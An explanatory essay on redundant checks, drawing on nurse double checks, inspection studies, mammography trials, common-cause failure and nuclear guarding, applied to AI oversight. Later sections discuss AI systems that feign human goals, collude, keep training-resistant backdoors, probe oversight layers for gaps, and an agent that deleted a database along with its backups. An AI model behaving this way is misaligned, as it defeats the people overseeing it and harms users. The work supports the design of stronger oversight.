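Double checking helped nurses catch both the wrong vial and the wrong dose, but the vial result is much firmer. Only 7 of the 21 pairs who double-checked caught the wrong dose, compared with 2 of the 22 who didn't, and that difference could be chance (p about 0.07 by a standard exact test). A second nurse seems to reliably catch an error that anyone can see by reading a label, but to help less when finding the error means redoing a calculation.

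Specific instructions for a second nurse can matter more than the presence of a second nurse. ECRI also lists a 2010 simulation in which a second nurse used a checklist to catch medicines meant for another patient. Nurses caught 15% of these errors with a general checklist and 80% with one that prompted them to verify the patient's identity. In the AI experiments, later stages also did better with a narrower question.

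Simulations test how well nurses can check doses, so field studies are needed to see how they check them on a busy ward. In 2016, observers at a children's hospital in Sydney followed 298 nurses while they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, in which the second nurse verifies the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. Nurses did an independent check for only 36 of those doses (1%). For 92.5%, they did a "primed" check, in which the first nurse told the second something about what to expect, such as the name of the drug.

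These primed checks had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. The rates are high because the observers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, apart from timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and wards, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the data were compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 doses lacked a full double check, so the study could have missed a modest benefit.

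Each check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes, and all the checks together took about 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital.

When policy left the choice to the nurses, they double-checked about a quarter of doses. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for the check. They may have asked when they were unsure, which would make this a human version of escalating uncertain cases. But because the nurses chose which doses to check, the checked doses may have differed from the others in ways that the statistical adjustment didn't remove.

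*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama et al., 2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence to say whether double checking reduces errors or harm. It rated three studies as good, and only one of those found fewer errors with a double check. Nurses carried out the double checks 52% to 97% of the time, and most of the comparative studies did not establish whether the checks were independent.

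*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) points out that a record of a completed double-check can mean anything from separate verification by the second nurse to a quick confirmation of what the first nurse said. The review lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a free colleague among the reasons nurses skip the check. An AI developer's log that "a reviewer approved" an action is similarly ambiguous, because it doesn't show whether the reviewer assessed the action independently or went along with the model's verdict.

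### Independent checks by nurses

A recent randomised simulation tested whether independent double checks catch more errors than single checks. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals worked in pairs and gave medicines using both methods, with 640 chances to detect planted errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors with single checks and 77.7% with independent double checks.

Nurses working alone missed 33.7%, and pairs missed 22.3%. That improvement is about half of what we would expect if the two nurses' misses were unrelated, in which case pairs would have missed 11.4% (33.7% squared). If each nurse worked as carefully in the pair as alone, the result corresponds to a correlation (phi) of about 0.5 between their misses.

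The average hides a sharp difference by experience.

| | Single check | Independent double check | Double check if misses were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses with less than 5 years' experience | 73.0% caught | 67.0% caught | 92.7% caught |
| More experienced nurses | 63.2% caught | 82.5% caught | 86.5% caught |

The second check worked nearly as well for the experienced nurses as it would if misses in the two checks were unrelated. It had no measurable effect for the other nurses, since the fall from 73% to 67% could be due to chance. The double check also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

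*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion piece in Hospital + Healthcare by the researchers who ran the trial, argues more broadly against mandatory double checks. "Ineffective" overstates the trial's result, since double checking caught more errors overall and many more among experienced nurses. The case against requiring double checks everywhere is stronger. The piece cites an evaluation that monitored 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths in hospital when a requirement to double-check high-risk medicines ended. Deaths from medication errors are rare enough that monitoring on this scale could miss a small increase, but the finding suggests that the requirement had not been preventing a great many serious errors.

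### Two inspections of the same program

Porter, Siy, Toman and Votta tested whether code should go through one inspection or two, using a commercial product that was still being developed. They published the results in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* (1997). For each piece of code, they randomly chose whether one or two teams would inspect it and whether each team would have one, two or four reviewers, drawn from a pool of 11 experienced developers. When there were two teams, they also varied whether the code's author had to repair the defects the first team found before the second team began.

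None of these choices made a significant difference to how effectively the inspections found defects, but some made the process take much longer from start to finish, especially requiring defects to be repaired between the two inspections. Most of this kind of delay is waiting, since the second team can't start until the author has finished and everyone has a free hour in common. The experiment had so few developers that it could have missed a modest benefit, but it still shows that a second review can add days to a project without a detectable effect on quality.

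AI review has a similar repair step when an agent revises its work after each review and resubmits it. Here too, each later check has to wait for the one before. If the second check doesn't need the corrected version, running both on the original at the same time avoids that wait.

### How a second check can weaken the first

Human double checks have sometimes had disappointing results because people tend to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone, which psychologists call social loafing. Either checker may relax, the first because someone else will look afterwards and the second because someone already has.

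In the nurse trial, first checkers were less careful when someone else would check after them. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 26% more errors when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. If they caught 73% of errors alone, they caught roughly 58% as first checkers.

A simple calculation shows how much of this a stack can absorb. Let m be the first check's miss rate when it works alone, and m′ its miss rate once a second check is in place. Let r be the share of the first check's misses that the second check also misses. The stack then misses m′·r of all harmful outputs, and it does better than the original single check only if:

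m′ < m / r

If the first check misses 10% of errors when used alone and the second misses half of those that reach it, the first check's miss rate can rise to 20% before the benefit of the second check disappears. If the second check is weaker, a much smaller rise cancels the benefit.

| Share of the first check's misses that the second also misses | First check may slip from 10% to |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
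| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 95% | 10.5% |

The early-career nurses seem to have missed so many more errors as first checkers that pairs did worse than one nurse alone, or at least no better. They missed 27% of errors alone and about 42% as first checkers, so the second nurse had to catch 36% of the errors the first one missed to make up the difference. The pairs caught 67% of errors in total, which implies that the second nurse caught only about 21% of those the first one missed. These figures are rough because they combine separate estimates, each with a wide margin of error.

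The testers in Anthropic's study come close to the last row of the table. They missed 110 (95%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If adding the human check raised the classifier's miss rate from 11.0% to just 11.6%, the two together would do no better than the classifier did alone. A developer could easily cause an increase of that size by raising the threshold for blocking in the belief that a person will also see the command.

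The condition is slightly too strict, because r may fall as the first check gets worse. A tired or complacent first checker starts to miss obvious errors as well as subtle ones, and a second checker can catch the obvious ones more easily.

Carelessness in the second check is less dangerous than in the first. It wastes time, but when a flag from either check is enough to flag an output, the two checks together miss more than the original single check only if the first check gets worse. So for a team that puts AI first and people second, the main risk is that the human check adds less than its performance alone would suggest.

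### People who inspect after a machine

*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) measured that loss by asking 42 students to look for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards and marked the defects it found. In fact the inspection was staged, and the researchers set the marks themselves. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter 5 of the 24 defects were left unmarked.

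People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, a miss rate of about 15%. People who followed the robot found 3.3, a miss rate of about 34%, even though they spent as long on each board, searched as much of its surface, and rated their own effort as highly. Cymek and colleagues think that the people who followed the robot kept searching as usual but paid less attention to what they saw.

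An operator who monitors reviewers by the time they spend on each case would have missed this. To detect it, the operator would have to plant known errors that appear to have passed the first check and count how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic's vendor did something similar with its dangerous commands.

The evidence is thin, with only five defects and a few dozen people. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

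Despite the drop in attention, the robot and the person together missed far fewer defects than either did alone. The robot missed 5 of 96 defects (5.2%), and people working alone missed about 20% over the whole session. If the second inspector misses 34% of the defects the robot missed, the pair misses about 1.8% of all defects. With an inspector as attentive as those who worked alone, the pair would miss about 0.8%, so the drop in attention roughly doubled the number of defects that got past both. These estimates assume that people didn't remove any of the robot's correct marks.

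### When people keep up their effort

People do not always put in less effort when someone else checks the same work. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched 320 images resembling mammograms for a rare target, the letter E. In the first experiment, some worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team of two. Team members could not see each other's marks.

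| Blind inspection | Alone | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 40% | 71% |
| False alarms per 320 images | 1.6 | 3.0 |

People in teams worked as hard as people working alone, whether they inspected first or second. First inspectors found about 50% of the targets and second inspectors about 46%. If their misses had been unrelated, teams would have found about 73%, which is very close to the actual 71%. The errors of two people who inspect separately can therefore be much closer to independent than those of two language-model judges usually are. False alarms nearly doubled, as expected under the any-flag rule when the two inspectors' false alarms don't overlap.

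In Cymek's second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks they believed were the first inspector's. The marks were perfect for three quarters of the session and then stopped. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors and 7.6 for people working alone, but they did not do significantly worse than those working alone. In the final quarter, the teams found 67% of the targets, compared with 36% for people working alone.

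Seeing the marks also made second inspectors more reluctant to add their own. They averaged 0.4 false alarms, compared with 1.6 for people working alone and 3.8 for first inspectors. In some settings, fewer false alarms might be worth a few missed targets.

Cymek found no clear advantage for either blind or open inspection, which is surprising because hospital guidance strongly favours independent checks. Other experiments that Cymek reviews did find large drops in checking. In one set, people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who saw the verdicts of a highly reliable partner checked far less themselves, although the pairs still caught more problems than individuals did. In another study, two people monitoring an automated plant side by side did no more cross-checking in total than one person alone. In a document-checking experiment, second readers spent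 less time and missed more errors after a very reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one.

Together, the experiments suggest that people check least carefully when they are busy, can see the earlier verdict and have learned that it is nearly always right. A developer approving a good coding agent's commands fits this description fairly well. Better first checks make people less careful still, because they leave fewer errors to find and give people more reason to trust the earlier verdict.

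### AI that decides which scans need two readers

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could decide which scans need both. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software scored each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10, and one radiologist read scans scored 1 to 9 while two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

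This design is close to uncertain-case escalation, except that a human reads every scan and the second reader gets the riskiest cases instead of the most doubtful ones. It cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. If standard reading means two readings per scan, then a little over a tenth of the scans in the AI group got a second reader.

The trial's final results came out in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) counts interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Their number is the closest available measure of harmful misses in screening.

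| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers caught) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) summarises. On these measures, the new arrangement caught more cancers with no more false alarms and much less work. This is the strongest case for selective human review in any of these trials.

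But the trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial was designed to show that the AI group's rate was not more than 20% higher, and it narrowly met that goal, since the data are consistent with a rate up to 18% higher.

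Most of the gain in sensitivity comes from the extra cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same interval rate as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same rate of cancer, but detected and interval cancers total about 8.0 per 1,000 women in the AI group and about 6.8 in the control group. Unless this difference is due to chance, AI-supported reading probably found some cancers that would not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding these early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed, and we can't tell which from the detection rate alone.

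MASAI also does not cleanly compare one reader with two. According to Lund University, the software determined how many radiologists would read each scan and also marked suspicious areas for them. A scan read by one radiologist in the AI group was therefore still, in effect, checked twice. The results show that one radiologist with AI support can replace two radiologists on most scans, but not that most scans need only one check.

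According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the difference in detection was not yet statistically significant in an earlier report on the first 80,033 women (6.1 against 5.1 per 1,000), and 1.5% of women in both groups had false positives.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes two other trials with consistent results. In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI detected 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and AI alone detected 2% fewer. Both results met the trial's standard for being no worse. In a Korean study where a single radiologist reads each scan, AI support raised detection from 5.0 to 5.7 per 1,000 without significantly changing the number of women called back. The review advises against averaging the three trials, since each addressed a different question. In all three, though, AI could do a second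 reader's work, even where there had been no second reader, without meaningfully lowering detection.

### Two people to confirm a biometric match

Under Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Such a system might compare faces in camera footage with a database and propose a name. The rule does not cover systems that only confirm that someone is who they claim to be, such as a face scan that unlocks a phone.

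This is the any-flag rule, since either person can stop the identification. Fewer wrong identifications lead to action, such as stopping an innocent person, but reviewers also reject more correct ones. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 identifications and 100 are wrong. If each reviewer mistakenly confirms 20% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the right ones, a single reviewer lets 20 wrong identifications through and blocks 45 right ones. Two reviewers whose errors are independent let 4 through and block about 88. The requirement doesn't help with people the system failed to recognise, because reviewers see only the matches it proposes.

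On paper, the word "separately" rules out the primed checks that were common on the Sydney wards. But the system can still influence both reviewers, because each starts from the name it proposed. Both may also make the same mistake if two faces look very alike. To test whether the second confirmation catches errors, an organisation could mix in identifications it knows are wrong and measure how often both reviewers confirm them.

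The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception because authorities in those areas have the most reason to identify people at a distance. The requirement is also not yet in effect. High-risk systems of this kind originally had to comply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed this to 2 December 2027.

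## Accident records and analyses of shared causes of failure

A few hundred test cases seldom include the rare condition that disables every safeguard at once. If such a condition affects one harmful action in 10,000, there is only about a 5% chance that it appears among the 560 that Yang used. Accident records contain these conditions because they cover much longer periods of operation. They are poor evidence of how often safeguards fail together, because incidents that a second safeguard stopped are rarely investigated. But they show how safeguards that seemed separate failed for the same reason.

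### Where the holes lie

The usual picture of layered safety is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. As Dung and Mai describe it, each safeguard is a slice of cheese, and its holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only if the holes in every slice line up.

In the Swiss cheese model, a few more slices make accidents very unlikely only if each slice has its holes in different places, so that they line up only by chance. People often overlook this condition. If one cause makes a hole in the same place in every slice, another slice of the same kind adds no protection there. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the model as a combination of diversity and defence in depth, so the slices need to differ as well as be numerous. They also point out that complex systems often fail because parts that each work as specified interact in ways nobody expected. The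 model has no obvious place for such accidents, since they can happen without a hole in any slice.

### The beta factor

When several components fail for the same reason, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it by a shared cause and a "coupling mechanism", which is whatever exposes all the components to that cause.

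The beta factor is the share of a component's failures that come from causes that disable all the components together. Punnekkat, of Mälardalen University in Sweden, explains in a literature review that it has become the standard model because IEC 61508, a safety standard that applies across industries, considers it. If each of k identical channels fails with probability q, the chance that all of them fail is approximately:

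beta·q + ((1−beta)·q)^k

The first term is the chance that a shared cause makes every channel fail, and the second is the chance that all channels fail at once from separate causes. Suppose each channel fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared. Two channels then fail together 0.1% of the time from the shared cause and about 0.008% of the time (0.9% of 0.9%) by coincidence.

| Channels | All fail, if independent | All fail, if beta is 0.1 |
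|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% |

The second channel cuts failures to about a ninth, and the third reduces them almost no further. A beta (the share of failures that have a common cause) of 0.1 is realistic for engineered equipment. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, writes that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures and concludes that adding identical units beyond two or three usually helps little.

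For rare failures, beta and phi are nearly equal. The two channels in the table have a phi of only about 0.1, but they fail together eleven times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

The example also shows why accident records are full of shared causes. The shared cause accounts for over 90% of joint failures with two channels and 99.9% with three. The second channel prevented about 89% of the failures a single channel would have had, but someone who reads only the accident reports might conclude that redundancy is useless.

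We can apply the same model to the two judges in Yang's data that each missed 59 of 560 harmful actions, 29 of which both missed. These counts give a beta of about 0.46, which implies that adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the joint miss rate below about 4.9%. This limit is probably too pessimistic for checks that differ, because the model assumes that a shared cause always defeats every channel. Yang's fourth judge caught some of the actions that the other three all missed.

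The hardest part is choosing beta. Nuclear engineers estimate such parameters from databases of past common-cause failures, but AI checks are too new to have a long record of them.

### Two seals in the cold

On the space shuttle Challenger, two O-rings sealed a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters. If hot gas burned through the primary ring, the secondary ring was meant to contain it. The shuttle launched in January 1986 in colder weather than any earlier shuttle launch, and the cold made both rings less resilient. Hot gas escaped through the joint and penetrated the external fuel tank, and the shuttle exploded.

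In the engineers' terms, the cold was the shared cause, and the rings' position in the same joint was the coupling mechanism. None of the many earlier tests had shown both rings losing their resilience together.

The second ring also affected the decision to launch. Four senior managers at Morton Thiokol, the booster contractor, had supported a postponement the night before. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, quoted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*, they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. Sagan concludes that confidence in the backup led them to accept the launch.

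Others explain the decision differently. The official inquiry emphasised pressure to launch on schedule, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed an engineering culture that gradually came to treat risky conditions as acceptable. These explanations can all be true, and none of their proponents disputes that the cold made both seals fail.

The PocketOS deletion was similar, because one call deleted both the database and its backups. Backups like these can help if the database becomes corrupted, but not if the agent has permission to delete both.

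### How an extra safeguard can make things worse

Sagan used Challenger in a broader argument about nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that adding guards could reduce security through shared causes of failure, shirking and overconfidence.

Sagan's example of a shared cause is an aircraft engine that catches fire and destroys the other engines. He assumes that 40% of engine failures are of this kind. If each engine also has a 1% chance of failing on a flight (far too high for a real engine) and one working engine can keep the aircraft in the air, the chance of losing the aircraft is 1% with one engine, 0.80% with two and 1.20% with three. The third engine adds little protection against ordinary failures, since two engines seldom fail together, but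 it is another possible source of fire.

This is worse than the beta-factor model allows, because extra channels in that model may be useless but never do harm. *Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, one component's failure causes another's, as with the fire. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the components disables them all, as the cold did. An extra component can harm the rest only in a cascading failure.

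An extra check that only returns a verdict does no such damage by itself, though reliance on it can still weaken the other checks.

A guard who helps the attackers is the equivalent of the engine fire. *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, cites a database in which guards were responsible for 41% of insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites. Hiring more guards raises the chance of hiring such a person. But Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force is also better able to withstand one traitor, and has enough people to require two at every critical post.

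Shirking is the social loafing described in the previous section. Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes two F-15 pilots who each had to confirm the identity of two helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and said only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed the other had identified them correctly. Anyone reading a record of two confirmations would have thought two people had checked.

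Sagan's numerical model of shirking starts with one guard who is 75% effective. Each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn changed only the form of the loss, so that each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current value. The table shows the results, assuming the force fails only when every guard fails.

| Guards | Sagan: minus 15 points each | Bunn: minus 15% each | Bunn: minus 5% each |
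|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, a third guard does slight harm and six guards are worthless. In Bunn's mildest version, every guard up to the sixth helps. Bunn considers his model more plausible because many sites have large guard forces, but he notes that there are no public data on how strong the effect is. The table therefore shows only that the value of another guard depends on a number nobody has measured, and the same is true of another person reviewing AI outputs.

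The third danger, overconfidence, is that people respond to a new safeguard by taking more risk. According to Farnam Street, Sagan cites research that child-resistant caps on aspirin bottles led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. A developer who adds a second judge and then gives the agent access to live customer data may be making the same mistake.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three dangers (infiltration, shirking and overconfidence) on a computer. Managers in the simulation keep hiring guards until security seems adequate. Infiltration made security fall as they hired more guards. Shirking alone wasted guards but did not make security fall. Overconfidence alone did not make security fall either, but it kept the system close to the point where infiltration could do so.

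These results depend largely on the model's assumptions. In Ghaffarzadegan's model, shirking never reduces a guard's effectiveness below 55%, so enough hiring always makes up for it. Yet with the same figures, a force 20% larger than normal has 16% less power than the normal one, because each guard is only 70% as effective. Infiltration causes a lasting fall in security because managers' capacity to supervise stays fixed while the force grows. Security recovers if that capacity grows too.

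Another critic, Yellman, wrote that Sagan had overemphasised the dangers of redundancy. Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, considered redundancy of little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan reports that this was partly because Apostolakis doubted that an extra guard counts as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job alone. Similarly, in AI review, a filter that recognises only the topic of a conversation can't serve as a backup for the model that decides whether the conversation is harmful.

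Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) argue in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* that the value of another component depends on how common shared causes of failure are, how many components there already are and what each one costs. They call unqualified criticism of redundancy misguided. The beta factor table supports their view, since the second channel adds a great deal of benefit and the third adds almost none.

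### Seven alignment techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai asked which AI safety techniques would fail under the same conditions. Most of the seven techniques they studied shape a model during training or design, and they deliberately left out monitoring, so their analysis applies only indirectly to output checks. It is still relevant because a developer who combines several such techniques, like one who layers output checks, relies on them not to fail together.

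They considered seven conditions:

- Developers won't accept the technique's cost in money or performance.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share human goals.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in general (emergent misalignment).
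- Judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour learned in training generalises in dangerous ways.

For each technique, Dung and Mai asked whether each condition would create a non-negligible chance of failure. They answered by argument, drawing on published research. For example, they judged that collusion between AI systems threatens training on ratings by another model, because the two models might cooperate, but not training on human ratings, where only people supply the ratings.

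| Technique | What it involves | Conditions in which it fails, of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate outputs, and training rewards what they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | A model rates outputs using written principles | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two models argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
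| Representation engineering | Developers find and alter internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Scientist AI | A system explains and answers questions but pursues no goals | 1, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs, then trains them on the combined result | 2 |

The first three techniques are inexpensive and fit the way developers already train models. But they share five failure conditions, and the second and third have exactly the same six. By this count, using all three together adds hardly any protection beyond using one alone. Debate and representation engineering share only one failure condition, dangerous generalisation, so Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. It is still unclear whether debate works in practice.

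Scientist AI has the fewest clear failures, with only one, but this count makes it look better than it is. The failure is that developers may not accept its cost, and a technique provides no protection if nobody adopts it.

The table records reasoned judgements rather than measurements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory and uncertain. It gives a rare condition the same weight as a common one, and it counts a condition as shared even if one technique would fail under it occasionally and the other nearly always. It cannot be used to estimate beta or phi. Some entries are also debatable. Dung and Mai warn in their text that the AIs in iterated amplification may deceive or collude, but their table lists neither as a condition under which the technique fails. If the warning is right, the technique fails under four conditions instead of two.

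Hubinger and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally that three standard training methods, even in combination, can fail to remove a "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave only when its prompt contains a certain trigger. This is direct evidence that several techniques can fail together, though only for one kind of fault.

### Opponents who look for gaps

Beta factors and measured correlations describe how often safeguards fail together when no one is trying to defeat them, but an intelligent opponent can choose the conditions the safeguards face. OscarD argues that such an opponent can probe every layer and target its weakest point, and that a capable enough opponent may get past any number of weak layers with little extra effort. In that case, one very strong layer would be better than many weak ones.

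Bunn makes the same distinction between safety, which deals with random hazards and human error, and security, which deals with people who may think of something the designers did not. So even layers that were found to fail independently when measured may not stop an opponent who looks for what all of them miss.

OscarD's own reply is that a layer can be useful even if it is unlikely to stop an attack, because it may slow attackers down, force them to use more resources and reveal that an attack is under way. Bunn similarly says that a security system must detect, delay and defeat attackers, since guards who learn of an attack too late can't stop it. The joint miss rate leaves out the benefits of detection and delay. If a weak layer flags one attempt in five and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one flag in ten attempts is 89%. Even an enforced delay of one minute might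 have given a monitor or a person time to stop the PocketOS deletion.

Both benefits depend on someone noticing the flags and acting on them, and neither helps if the first attempt succeeds and can't be undone. OscarD would prefer a single strong safety argument that is easy to check, but admits that such arguments are hard to find and that any one of them may contain an unnoticed flaw. That seems a good reason to keep several layers even against a capable opponent, as long as the extra layers don't take away the effort needed to make one of them strong.

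The importance of this objection depends on the threat. An agent that deletes too much while trying to help is not searching for gaps in the checks, so correlations measured on ordinary actions are the right evidence for that case. For deliberate misuse, it is better to measure how often people trying to get past all the layers of review succeed. Bunn recommends collecting data from mock attacks on nuclear sites for the same purpose. He warns that the defenders know when a test is happening, which probably hides shirking, and the results also depend on how inventive the mock attackers are.
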